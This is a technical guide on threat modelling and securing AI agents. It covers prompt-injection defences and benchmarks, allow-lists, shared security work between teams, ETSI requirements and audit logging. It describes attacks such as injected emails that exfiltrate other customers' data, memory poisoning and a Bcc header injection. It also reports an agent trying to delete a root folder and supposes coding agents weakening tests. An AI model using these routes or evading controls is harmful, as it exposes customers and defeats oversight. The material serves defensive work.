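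The attacker can still steal data without changing the program. If they put someone else's booking number in the email, the third line fetches that person's record and the last line sends it to the attacker. Only the labels stop this, because the record's label would list the customer it belongs to as its only permitted reader, and the policy for sending email would refuse any other recipient. Somebody has to write that policy, as well as the condition in the booking rule.

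CaMeL's main drawback is its limited flexibility. The program can contain branches, but the privileged model has to write them before it receives any data. It also needs the exact format of each tool's results in advance. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simple filters, because the system may have to write a program, correct its errors and call the quarantined model several times. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, estimate that processing ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They also point to leaks through side channels. For example, if a program makes one web request for each item on a confidential list, the server's owner can work out the list's length by counting the requests.

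CaMeL's protection does not automatically carry over when agents work together, because one agent can pass on untrusted data that the next one treats as an instruction.

### Benchmark results

CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, according to Tallam and Miller. That benchmark suits it, because only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, count this as a flaw and built a harder test. All of their 60 tasks require replanning, and all contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. A defence can't succeed there by ignoring every outside instruction. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the results were:

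| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filters text | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan and checks departures from it | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against a policy | 6.7% | 1.7% |
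| CaMeL | Runs a fixed program | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL blocked every attack but completed no tasks, so the result doesn't show that it can stop attacks while doing useful work. Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25.0% of tasks, compared with 51.7% without a defence. Li and colleagues found that Progent struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools, and that its errors built up until it had blocked almost everything useful. The filters either let many attacks through or treated helpful instructions as hostile.

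Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, so their test leaves out human approval, which many companies would use to handle a blocked call. The models in the table are also old by now, and completion rates fall less for stronger ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks with five models. It cut the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In their separate attack tests, it reduced the average share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. They used no security policies, so this tests the fixed program and not the labels. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this doesn't show it is immune, since attackers who adapt have broken every frontier model in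 large tests.

The best recent trade-off comes from ROPE. Before a task starts, a model that sees only trusted input decides where each sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, may come from. The choices include the user's request, an authenticated source that the user named and the user's protected records. The agent can then change its plan freely, but before any call that changes something or sends data out, software checks that the value appears in an accepted source. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues report:

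| | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |

In the same comparison, DRIFT completed 18.3% of tasks and Progent 6.7%. Three of ROPE's five authors also worked on AgentDyn, so a test by another group would be welcome.

The booking platform's mail rule is a hand-written version of the same idea, since it accepts only addresses from protected records. But ROPE alone probably wouldn't prevent the data theft, because it always allows read-only calls, and a reply to the customer who wrote in has a legitimate recipient.

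Results are worse when agents work through a shell. *INFUSE* (2026) tested adaptations of CaMeL and Progent that check shell commands, and found no measurable gain in security from either. The Progent adaptation also reduced the number of completed tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models for which this was measured. *INFUSE* did not test the full systems. A likely reason for the poor results is that one shell command can do almost anything, so it is hard to write a useful condition on its text. Giving the support agent two narrow tools and no shell avoids the problem.

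*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of attacks on agents and 11 benchmarks. It found that they measured success in different ways, rarely tested defences against attackers who adapt, and mostly covered single agents. A team should therefore use these percentages as a guide to which designs to try, then test those designs on its own tasks, measuring both the attacks blocked and the work lost.

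### Rules that go out of date

A correct rule can stop protecting a system when the system changes. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another supplier and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on its stored authorisation decisions. The attacker can then use sensitive account functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

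The booking policy looks up the case and the customer's address at each call instead of relying on stored decisions. Loading all the addresses each morning would be faster, but a customer who reported a stolen mailbox at noon would remain exposed until the next day.

Allow-lists also go out of date. The agencies warn that an incomplete or outdated list may give an agent access beyond its intended privileges. For example, a former supplier may let its web domain lapse, and an attacker who buys the domain will receive whatever the agent sends there. A list drawn from live customer records needs little upkeep. Each entry in a list kept by hand needs an owner and an expiry date, and the software should drop the entry if nobody renews it. The agencies also recommend listing approved tools by version, so that an update has to pass a review before the agent can use it.

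To withdraw an agent's access, the booking developer needs a way to both stop its task and cancel its credentials. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and that cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Short-lived credentials limit the damage if either step fails.

### Requirements that resist coding

Programmers cannot write a condition for "appropriate" human oversight, because the word calls for a judgement about a particular action, and sensible people may disagree. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that tries to renew an expiring document-signing subscription so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, so checks on suppliers and amounts would allow the renewal. But renewing means entering into a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

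Teams usually replace the vague word with a list of events that software can recognise. For each kind of consequential action, OpenAI recommends defining the enforced limit, the required approval and the way to recover. Suppose the booking developer gives the agent a separate account for jobs that change bookings. The list could include:

| Event | Enforced limit | Approval | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
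| Cancelling unpaid bookings | 10 a day | The developer, above the limit | Restore from the change history |
| Cancelling a paid booking | None without approval | The developer, who sees the customer and the amount | Reinstate it and contact the customer |
| Starting or renewing a contract | Refuse | The developer does it by hand | Cancel within the notice period |

Tallam and Miller propose three broader tiers. Reading open data needs only a basic check, changes within the user's own environment need a quick confirmation if they involve untrusted data, and irreversible or external actions need strong approval. These tiers are easier to maintain across hundreds of tools, though the team still has to assign each action to a tier.

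Sometimes a team can redesign the system to avoid the need for a judgement. Software can't reliably judge whether a reply reveals "inappropriate" information about another customer, but it can give the model only the records of the customer receiving the reply. Where a judgement is still needed, the software can at least block the action until a named person has made the decision. The owner should also record why the chosen limits are appropriate, since a later reader can't work that out from the numbers alone.

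The limits themselves need a threat model. If the rule allowed 10 cancellations per command, the agent could cancel 400 bookings in 40 commands without asking anyone. The software therefore has to count cancellations per day.

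## How developers and security staff share the work

So far, the booking platform's developer has done every job alone, from drawing the system to setting the daily limit on cancellations. Most companies divide these jobs between developers and security staff. Suppose the platform now employs eight developers, a product owner who decides what the agent should do, and one security engineer.

### What each side knows

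Developers know how the system works today, including its undocumented shortcuts, while security staff know what attackers try and which safeguards tend to fail. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed security specialists. One complained that the documentation they received was almost never up to date. Another thought that developers could do most of a threat model themselves once they had seen it done, but would still miss the "last 5%" that a security expert notices.

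Developers' knowledge has gaps too. *Challenges and Experiences with Applying Microsoft Threat Modeling in Agile Development Projects* (Cruzes, Jaatun and colleagues, 2018) describes work with five teams at a small transport software company. The teams admitted that they didn't know how parts of the system worked, especially those with a lot of old code. Operations staff, who keep the software running, were a great help in the STRIDE discussions. Two of the Dutch interviewees said the same of incident responders, who see which weaknesses attackers actually use, but the responders rarely had time to attend.

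Threat modelling for an agent also requires someone who knows how models behave. *AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 research agenda, warns that projects that lack either machine learning or security expertise risk producing threat models that are too abstract to act on or too narrow to anticipate new threats. A machine learning specialist might point out, for example, that a model that is refused one route may look for another.

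A joint threat model gives developers and security engineers one list of threats, each with an owner and an acceptance test that the software must pass before the team counts the work as finished. If each group keeps its own list, the security engineer's risk register and the developers' backlog will soon describe the same problem in different words.

### One threat from the design session to the release

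For example, the agent might misread a request and cancel hundreds of bookings. The team meets for an hour to discuss this threat before anyone builds the cancellation tool.

The security engineer proposes that the gateway enforce the limit of ten cancellations a day. A developer then mentions that the platform now runs two copies of the gateway to handle the load. Each copy would keep its own count, and the agent could cancel 20. The security engineer hadn't known about the second copy, and the developers hadn't seen it as a way past the limit. They decide to keep the count in the database, which both copies share, and write the ticket before anyone leaves the room:

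| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | The agent cancels many bookings by mistake, in small batches |
| Requirement | ETSI provision 5.1.2-6, on limiting permissions |
| Rule | At most 10 unpaid bookings a day across both gateways; anything else needs a person's approval |
| Owner | The developer who maintains the cancellation tool |
| Acceptance tests | The 11th cancellation fails. If nine have gone through and two more arrive together, only one succeeds. If the counter is unavailable, nothing happens |
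| Residual risk | Ten wrong cancellations a day, which the product owner accepts |
| Reopen if | The limit rises or another tool can change bookings |

The code change is short:

```
cancel(booking):
    begin transaction
        lock today's counter
        if booking is paid or counter >= 10:
            undo and ask for approval
        mark booking as cancelled
        counter = counter + 1
    commit
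```

The lock makes one gateway wait for the other. Without it, both could read a count of nine at the same moment and each allow one more cancellation, bringing the total to 11.

Before the release, an automated pipeline runs the acceptance tests on a copy of the database and stops the release if one fails. The security engineer also spends a few minutes trying to get around the rule, and finds that the agent's database account can still change the bookings table directly, which would let the agent bypass the tool and its limit. The owner therefore restricts the account to running this one procedure, and the team adds an acceptance test to check that direct changes fail. The ticket stays open until both changes are made.

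Many real threats never get this far. Cruzes and colleagues asked one person in each team to write up the threats as risks after the sessions, and sometimes had to ask many times.

### Three ways to divide the work

A company can organise threat modelling in at least three ways. In rough terms, they compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Cost | Speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The security team models alone | Many specialist hours, few developer hours | Quick for one system, but teams queue | The model describes an outdated design, and developers don't act on it |
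| Developers model with a trained colleague | Training, and hours from the whole team | No queue, but the work competes with features | The team misses unfamiliar attacks, and follow-up slips |
| A central team supplies reusable models | High at the start, low for each further system | Quickest for standard designs | Teams copy the list and overlook what is different about their own system |

The queue can get long. If one security engineer finishes one model a week and the company has 60 teams, each team gets a turn about every 14 months. Security teams in the Dutch organisations were working through a backlog of high-risk live applications, which left them less time to help with new designs. Verreydt and colleagues also point out that developers who take no part miss the security awareness that many interviewees considered a main benefit of threat modelling.

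The trained colleague is often called a security champion, a developer with an above-average interest in security who need not be an expert. At the transport company, champions drew most of the diagrams, scheduled the meetings and followed up the results. Sessions usually lasted one to two hours, and some teams spent more than ten hours on the diagram alone. Ten hours on the diagram and a two-hour session with six people add up to 22 hours of work, not counting any fixes. The champions didn't replace the expert, since one of the researchers ran the meetings.

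Reusable threat models suit companies with many similar agents. *AI Security Priorities* recommends starting with threats that concern everyone and adding others for each setting. A central team could describe once how a hostile email reaches a tool, and each product team would add its own tools and data. But one Dutch interviewee warned that teams tend to repeat whatever the training examples contain. A template should therefore contain questions, such as "Which tools can send data out without approval?", with the answers left blank.

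A mixture seems best for most companies. Champions can handle ordinary changes, a central team can model the parts that many products share, and the specialists can join the few sessions where a mistake would do serious damage.

### What happens in real teams

Verreydt and colleagues spoke to 13 security practitioners at seven organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and transport, each with thousands of employees. A typical session brought together the development team, the product owner and an architect, with a facilitator from the security team. Managers usually heard only the results. Everyone agreed that teams should revisit their models, yet most did the exercise only once. Follow-up was mostly ad hoc and depended on the product owner's priorities.

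Cruzes and colleagues observed eight sessions and listed 21 challenges. Teams struggled to decide how detailed the diagram should be and whom to invite when a threat crossed several products. Most never documented their assets after the meeting because they didn't see how it would be useful. One product owner was very helpful but steered the discussion towards his own view of the system, and the others spoke less. The researchers had introduced both the method and the champions, so the findings come from a company that had unusual help.

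Bernsmed, Cruzes and colleagues (2021) combined four studies in *Adopting threat modelling in agile software development projects*: observations of five teams in one organisation, interviews with eight people from four organisations, a survey of 45 students, and interviews with seven teams at one organisation. According to Verreydt and colleagues, they also found that developers were the main participants and that threat modelling needed a better place in the development pipeline. The five observed teams are probably the ones at the transport company, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

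The Dutch interviewees mostly opposed making threat modelling compulsory. They expected developers to treat it as a box-ticking exercise if it were required, and one feared that people would stop writing problems down. A company that wants to conform to ETSI's standard must still analyse threats, but it could let each team choose how to find them and require a ticket, an owner and a test for every serious one. These views call for some caution, because most of the interviewees advocated threat modelling and none came from an organisation that had tried it and given up.

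### Teams that build agents

Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM for *The Perils of Agency* (2026). The developers ranked the risks to their own product, then drew a diagram of one risk's causes and consequences, with controls for each. Nineteen raised inaccurate models, whose errors build up over many steps, and ten raised attacks on the tools and data an agent can reach. The developers prioritised risks to the product's success, such as failures in production or losing users, over wider harms such as lost privacy.

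Many of these developers set an agent's limits in its prompt, though one admitted that "the constraints are not really constraints". At another team, the cybersecurity staff flagged an agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer. The developers also used stronger controls, including access limits and human oversight, but they lacked reliable ways to tell whether the controls worked. Security staff could probably help most by writing acceptance tests for these controls.

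The developers also hesitated over controls that made the agent less useful or delayed the product. A security engineer who only proposes removing the agent's tools will therefore meet resistance. The booking team's daily limit was easier to accept because the agent could still do its normal work.

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three AI-specific methods at a smaller firm, to a system that reads customers' emails and PDFs and produces market reports. Seven of the firm's developers then read the results and rated the methods, giving the highest ratings to the only one that came with a software tool. One developer said the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. To adopt such a method, the developers wanted a link to their ticket system, clear ownership, templates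 and short training sessions.

The developers didn't use the methods themselves, so their ratings show what they thought of somebody else's analysis. None of the three methods identified supply chain weaknesses or agents with too much freedom to act, so a developer reading the report would have had to think of those threats without its help.

### Passing threats from one company to another

Developers and security staff may work for different companies. Suppose a software company sells the email assistant to a law firm. In ETSI's terms, the software company is the Developer because it creates or adapts the AI system. The law firm is the System Operator because it deploys the system, and also the Data Custodian because it controls who may use the mail. The lawyers are End-users. One organisation can hold several roles. The booking platform, for example, is Developer, System Operator and Data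 Custodian.

Under Provision 5.1.3-2, a Developer that finds a threat it can't resolve has to tell the System Operator, which can then add the threat to its own threat model. The System Operator has to tell End-users about it too. For the email assistant, one such threat is hidden text that distorts a summary.

ETSI only recommends that the message describe the risk, its possible impact and what to do about it. The software company could probably meet the compulsory part with "AI output may be affected by malicious content", which wouldn't help a lawyer much. A better notice would be:

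Hidden text in an email can change its summary, which could then show a false deadline or bank account number. It is safer to open the original email before acting on either.

The wording does not address threats that a Developer could resolve but decides not to, perhaps because the fix costs too much. The safest reading is that the Developer should pass on every threat that remains open. The provision also covers only information sent downstream. If the law firm finds a new attack, it can report it through the vulnerability disclosure policy that ETSI requires the Developer to publish, but a named contact and a deadline in the contract would be more dependable.

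Under provision 5.1.4-4, Developers "should" verify that the controls specified by the Data Custodian are in the system. The law firm might specify that the assistant must never read a folder of sealed court files. The software company can check that its product works without access to that folder, but the law firm's mail server enforces the limit, and the software company may not be able to log in to that server. The two would have to test together. They could put a dummy message in the sealed folder and try to open it with the assistant's credential. Provision 5.2.5-2 already requires the System Operator to test before deployment with the Developer's support.

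Where another company is responsible for a risk in its infrastructure, the law firm "should" also get assurance that this company can deal with it (5.1.3-3). The firm can get this assurance more easily before it signs the contract. A Dutch interviewee said that fixing a problem at an outside host took tickets, long email conversations and phone calls. By contrast, Verreydt and colleagues report that threat modelling during one purchase led to requirements that later prevented a ransomware attack.

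### When coding agents write the software

Coding agents, which write and change software themselves, can alter a system many times between meetings. *The Agentic SDLC* (Anderson, 2026), a position paper published by the US insurer GEICO, argues that this makes threat modelling more necessary. A coding agent lacks a human developer's assumptions about whom and what the system trusts, and has only what somebody wrote down.

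For example, a coding agent asked to make the booking platform's cancellations faster might remove the lock on the counter, since waiting for it takes time. Cancellations would still work in ordinary use. The test with two simultaneous requests would catch the mistake, but only if the agent can't edit or delete the test. Changes to security tests should therefore need the security engineer's approval.

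Anderson would drop manual threat modelling as a step before coding and stop asking developers for the same information several times. An AI system would draft the threat model from the code and design documents and keep it up to date. Coding agents could consult it as they work, and an automatic check would block any change that departed from it. Security staff would set the policy, decide exceptions and keep control over high-stakes approvals. The files that instruct coding agents would also need security review, because an attacker who alters them can compromise everything the agents write.

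Anderson's diagnosis is more convincing than some of the evidence for it. Anderson gives no results from GEICO and takes many figures from companies that sell security tools. One such figure is that developers dismiss 65% of the issues that AI flags in code review, and Anderson concludes that the review no longer works as a control. But Anderson also cites an evaluation in which nearly two-thirds of warnings from code-scanning tools were false. If the AI reviewer was equally unreliable, developers would be right to dismiss about 65% of its warnings.

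A central threat library can also spread errors. Anderson lists OWASP's ASI05 as "Excessive Agency" and ASI06 as "Unsafe Defaults", but OWASP lists them as unexpected code execution and memory poisoning. A similar mistake in a library that coding agents consult would reach every team at once.

People must also still supply some of the input. An AI system might find the second gateway in the deployment files, but only the product owner can decide that ten wrong cancellations a day are tolerable. Developers may also lose the habit of thinking ahead. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which combines interviews with coding tasks, describes AI assistants as shifting developers' security awareness from preventing problems to reacting to them.

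Another proposal starts from user stories, the short descriptions of features that many teams plan with. Hossain, in *Automated Threat Modeling using Artificial Intelligence on User Stories within the SDLC*, designed this pipeline:

1. A developer submits a story, such as "As a user, I want to log in with my Google account."
2. A language model looks for threats in each STRIDE category.
3. For each threat it writes a task with a risk rating, acceptance criteria and references to security standards.
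4. A person approves the task or sends it back for the model to revise.
5. Approved tasks go into the team's backlog.

This would save a champion much of the writing that teams put off. But Hossain has so far tried it on only one login story, which ChatGPT wrote from a diagram of a practice application. GPT-5 produced 14 tasks and Gemini 10, with some overlap. Neither list included a check for outdated software components. Hossain only simulated the link to the ticket system by putting the output in a suitable format.

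A more serious problem is that working story by story can miss threats that arise from combining features. "The agent reads customers' emails" and "the agent looks up bookings" are both reasonable features, and the data theft becomes possible only when one agent has both. To catch this, the model would need the whole system's diagram as well as the new story. The risk rating is also based mainly on what an attacker could do, so it fits the mistaken cancellations badly. The reviewer also needs a way to reject a task permanently, because in Hossain's design the model keeps revising a rejected task until it meets the criteria, even if the threat was never real.

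### Does it slow delivery?

Many developers object that threat modelling delays their work and produces documents that nobody reads. *Agile Threat Modelling*, a workshop guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, lists typical complaints about long, exhaustive exercises, including "Takes too long" and "We never finished!" Cruzes and colleagues concede that any extra security activity can slow the delivery of features. The teams they studied covered much less of each diagram per meeting than the researchers expected, and some members became frustrated.

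Thoughtworks recommends doing threat modelling "little and often". The team sets a time limit, looks at one part of the system and puts the most valuable security work straight into its backlog. The Dutch practitioners valued the discussion more than the report, and some gave a presentation to save writing time. A finished threat model can also make it easier to prepare penetration tests, in which specialists attack the system with permission. Mbaka and Tuma cite earlier interviews in which practitioners saw value in STRIDE despite the manual effort.

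The practitioners are right that a long document is a poor goal, but short sessions can miss threats that cross several parts of a system. A company could also hold a longer session for major changes, such as adding a new tool.

It is harder to show that threat modelling is worth the time. One Dutch interviewee called the benefit "an article of faith". After a few months, a team can at least count how many of the threats it found led to a passing test or a signed decision to accept the risk. Another session will only add to the backlog if most of those threats are still in it.

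## Making the controls auditable

An auditor from a business customer, an insurer or a certification company who arrives a year after a ticket was closed can't draw on the booking team's memory of why it was closed. They have to rely on records and whatever tests the team lets them run. For each control, they need to know whether it exists, whether it operated throughout the audit period, and whether it reduces the threat.

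### Three questions about the allow-list

The recipient allow-list lets the agent reply only to the address on file for the customer it is helping. Each question about it needs different evidence:

| Question | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | The rule's code, the mail relay's settings, and a check that only the relay holds the mail password | The team may have installed it the day before the audit |
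| Did it operate throughout the period? | The history of changes to the rule, the relay's log and the results of regular tests | The rule may have worked all year without stopping the attack |
| Does it reduce the threat? | Attack tests, and the threat model's list of routes by which data can leave | An attacker may know a route that nobody tested |

Suppose the relay crashes on a Friday evening and a developer gives the gateway the mail password so that customers still get their replies. On Monday the developer repairs the relay and changes the password. An auditor who checks the settings in March will find them correct, even though the agent could write to anyone that weekend. Conversely, the container without network access may have run all year, yet a customer could still have stolen records by email.

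Many cloud companies already buy audits that separate the first two questions. In a SOC 2 audit, a Type 1 report covers whether controls are in place and suitably designed on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. A customer who accepts a Type 1 report would not learn from it what happened over the weekend.

The team can easily produce good evidence on the second question. An hourly job could use the agent's own credentials to try to email a forbidden address. The job would produce 8,760 results a year, and a missing or failed result would show roughly when the control was off.

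The third question calls for more judgement. ETSI's (2021) slides on testing radio equipment separate objective tests from subjective ones. Objective tests check that a function exists or gives the expected result for a given input. Assessing whether a risk analysis is adequate or whether safeguards suit the level of risk is subjective, so two competent auditors may disagree. The AI standard, EN 304 223, recommends independent security testers with skills relevant to the system, which should at least prevent the team from assessing its own work.

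### A record for one control

A traceability record links the requirement to everything the team did about it. For the allow-list, it could look like this:

| Link | Entry |
|---|---|
| Provision | ETSI 5.1.2-6, on limiting permissions |
| Permission | Send email from the support address, which the agent needs to answer customers |
| Threat | T-01: a customer's email makes the agent send out other customers' records |
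| Rule | R-01, version 3: the only recipient is the address on file |
| Enforcement point | The mail relay |
| Depends on | R-02: the agent can look up only this customer's records and can't edit any |
| Automated tests | A-01: the relay refuses another address. A-02: it refuses the right address with a hidden copy to someone else. A-03: it holds the email if it can't look up the address |
| Log | One entry for every attempt, whether the relay accepts or refuses it |
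| Owner | The developer who maintains the relay |
| Residual risk | The right customer may receive wrong information, which the product owner accepts |
| Reopen if | The agent gets another way to send messages, or the source of the addresses changes |

A matching log entry might read:

```
time:       2026-11-12 14:07:22 UTC
case:       4821, opened by email 88213
acting for: customer 1093
call:       send_reply to someone@example.net
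on file:    address record 1093, version 2
rule:       R-01, version 3
decision:   refused, recipient not on file
input:      email 88213, memory note 17
model:      version 5, system prompt version 12
```

The auditor can follow these links in either direction. The "depends on" line is easy to leave out, but without it a developer could later relax R-02, unaware that the mail rule relies on it.

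The auditor should also get a list of the agent's actual permissions from the mail server and the database, and check that each one has a record, because following the links won't reveal a permission that nobody recorded. In a guide to meeting the standard's provisions, ETSI (2025) suggests something similar for a chatbot connected to other services, such as a booking system. The team could list every integration with its permissions and ask a security specialist what harm the chatbot could do with them. ETSI also advises considering what would happen if the chatbot used the integrations in the wrong order.

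The guide also calls for a risk assessment that covers "all possible model states". No team can test every state of a large language model, but it can cover them all by assuming that an attacker wrote the model's output, as in the earlier test for enforceable controls.

### Records that software can read

A spreadsheet is enough for one agent, but a company with dozens will want software to check the links. NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a standard format for this, and it represents security documents as structured data in XML, JSON or YAML. One type of document holds a catalogue of controls, and another selects and adapts them, much as an overlay does. Others describe how a system implements the controls, how an assessor will test them, what the assessor found and which weaknesses the company still has to fix.

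In OSCAL, the relay would be a component that implements AC-06, the least-privilege control in SP 800-53. To track ETSI's provision 5.1.2-6 as well, the team could map it to AC-06 or write its own small catalogue. A script could then list every control that has no test or whose latest test is older than the latest change to its component. Auditors spend a lot of time finding these gaps by hand.

A correctly formatted OSCAL file can still contain false information. Software can confirm that R-01 links to a test called A-02, but a person has to read A-02 to check whether it tries to add a hidden recipient.

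### What ETSI asks for as evidence

Companies can't yet look up what evidence of threat analysis an assessor should ask for when judging conformity with EN 304 223. ETSI describes the standard's companion specification, TS 104 216, as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against its provisions. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reported in early 2026 that the specification was still in development, and ETSI doesn't appear to have published it since. The standard also lists TS 104 216 only as an informative reference, so a company doesn't have to use it to conform.

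The closest precedent is probably ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2020), a draft specification for assessing connected household products against an earlier baseline standard. In the final version, the manufacturer describes how its product meets each provision. The assessor judges whether the described design is good enough, then tests whether the product matches the description. If TS 104 216 works the same way, an assessor will read the threat model, then compare it with the running system.

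Until then, the best indication is the 2025 guide, which ETSI wrote for the standard's predecessor. The provisions on threat analysis are the same. The guide's examples suggest a file containing:

- each threat, with the likelihood and severity of its impact
- the safeguards against it, taken from standard OWASP or MITRE lists
- test cases that check whether each control works
- the threat modelling that the team did when it changed a setting
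- the approval of the threat model before deployment

These are only examples, and the guide exempts the smallest organisations from the last one. It suggests they use reusable templates in free diagram tools instead.

Writing for the UK government in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Hall says the standard turns principles into "clear, testable requirements" and will make audit evidence easier to produce. That is fair for the requirement to publish hashes, which an auditor can check in minutes. It is harder to accept for the requirement to analyse threats. An auditor can check that an analysis exists, but a two-line analysis would pass that check because the standard sets no minimum.

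Four provisions cover the records themselves:

| Provision | Duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-3 | Developers shall create an audit trail that includes the operation and lifecycle management of models, datasets and prompts | How long to keep it and how to protect it from changes |
| 5.2.4-1 | Developers shall maintain an audit trail of the system's design and the plans for maintaining it after deployment | Whether anyone carried out the plans |
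| 5.2.4-3 | Developers should keep a log of changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works | Whether to keep the log at all |
| 5.4.2-1 | System Operators shall log system and user actions | Which actions, and in how much detail |

The third one is oddly weak, given that a one-line change to a system prompt can alter everything an agent does. A strict auditor could argue that 5.1.2-3 already makes a log of prompt changes compulsory, since a company can hardly show that it manages the lifecycle of its prompts without one. The easiest way to avoid the argument is to keep the prompts in the same version control system as the code, which the guide also recommends.

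Provision 5.4.2-1 doesn't make clear whether a refused tool call counts as an action. A refused call should count, because refusals are the best evidence that the relay applies the rule. The next provision, 5.4.2-2, only recommends that operators analyse their logs, so a company could meet the compulsory part by collecting logs without reading them.

### A sample of 300 tool calls

An auditor who wants to know whether the agent kept to the mail rule might pick 300 of its emails at random and check each one by hand. Suppose none of them broke the rule. If the true share of violations is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

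p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If more than 0.99% of the emails broke the rule, fewer than one in twenty samples of this size would come out clean. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the sample size. Other samples give:

| Emails checked | Violations found | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0 | 0.99% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.57% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |

At ten replies a day, the agent sends 3,650 a year, and 1% of those is about 36. A company might accept 36 clumsy replies but probably not 36 emails that contain other people's bookings.

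A bigger problem is that the bound applies only to the traffic the auditor sampled. Nearly all of it came from honest customers, whereas an attacker deliberately sends unusual input. For example, the policy for support emails checks the recipient, the copied recipients and the attachments, but not the subject line. In an email's raw text, the subject and the list of recipients are separate lines near the top. If the relay inserted the subject unchecked, a subject containing a line break followed by "Bcc:" and an address would add a hidden recipient. Many mail libraries reject such subjects, but a small home-made relay might not.

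An honest customer's email would almost never lead to such a subject, so the auditor could check thousands of ordinary replies without finding the flaw. An attacker who knew about the flaw could exploit it every time. If somebody had exploited it once that year, a random sample of 300 from 3,650 emails would have only about an 8% chance of including that email.

Random samples are also a poor way to find outages. If the control was off for one day, a sample of 300 spread over the year has about a 58% chance of including any email from that day, and that email would probably be harmless anyway. The hourly test is much more likely to detect the outage.

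It is usually better to have software check every email. A script can compare each of the 3,650 recipients with the address on file when the agent sent the reply. It should take the recipients from the mail provider's delivery records, because the relay's own log would show only which recipient the relay recorded as approved. The auditor can then use the time saved for attack tests, and keep random sampling for questions that need a human reader, such as whether the agent promised refunds that the platform didn't owe.

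### How an agent's log can mislead

Even a complete log can lead an investigator to the wrong person. In the procurement scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, the attacker's payments looked legitimate because the trusted agent had made them. The "acting for" line in the log entry is meant to prevent this, but it helps only if the gateway fills it in from the case. If the model supplied the name, hostile text could change it. The line also doesn't prove who wrote the email, because somebody may have forged customer 1093's address. An investigator should read the line as "a message that appeared to come from customer 1093".

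The cause of an action may also come weeks before it. When the agent pays a refund because of a poisoned note in its memory, that day's log shows an ordinary request and payment. To find the attack, the investigator needs to know which notes were in the model's input and which email led the agent to write each one. For chatbots that retrieve documents, the 2025 guide recommends logging the search terms and the identifiers of the retrieved documents. The same approach works for memory, provided each note has an identifier and a recorded origin.

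The agent's own explanation of why it sent an email is weak evidence, because the model generates a plausible answer from the text it has, including any hostile text. The relay and the database should write the log, since they can record which requests they allowed. They should also send it to a machine that the agent can't reach, because an agent with a shell on the same workstation could edit the file. For critical systems with compliance requirements, the guide suggests write-once storage, which nobody can change afterwards. This also preserves any false entries, so it still matters which program writes the log.

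Logging more detail makes an investigation easier, but it also puts more of customers' personal data in the log. One compromise is to keep identifiers and decisions for a year or more, and the full text in a separate encrypted store for a much shorter time. The team may then be unable to explain an attack that starts with an old memory note, because the full text from when the note was written may have been deleted.

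### Why the same prompt may not reproduce an action

An investigator often can't settle the matter by giving the agent the same prompt again, because a language model normally picks each next fragment of text partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, results can differ. Computers round when they do arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a server may change the order depending on how many requests it handles together. If two fragments are almost equally likely, that tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that point may change too.

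When an agent is rerun, it has more chances to diverge from the original run because it acts over many steps. If each of five decisions has a 90% chance of going the same way as before, the whole sequence repeats only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The website it visited may also have changed since, and the supplier may have updated the model without changing its name.

Replaying the agent therefore can't show that the log is wrong or that the agent acted for the same reason both times. But the team can replay the rule, because the check on each tool call is ordinary software. Given the logged call, the case and the same version of the address record, version 3 of R-01 should return the same decision every time. An auditor can rerun a whole year of decisions this way and look into any that differ, provided the team keeps old versions of the rule and the address records.

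### Keeping the threat model current

All these records lose value when the threat model is out of date. A new tool can open another route for data to leave, and a wider permission can make an old attack more harmful. Even when the system diagram stays the same, a new model version may follow hostile instructions more often or be better at getting around restrictions.

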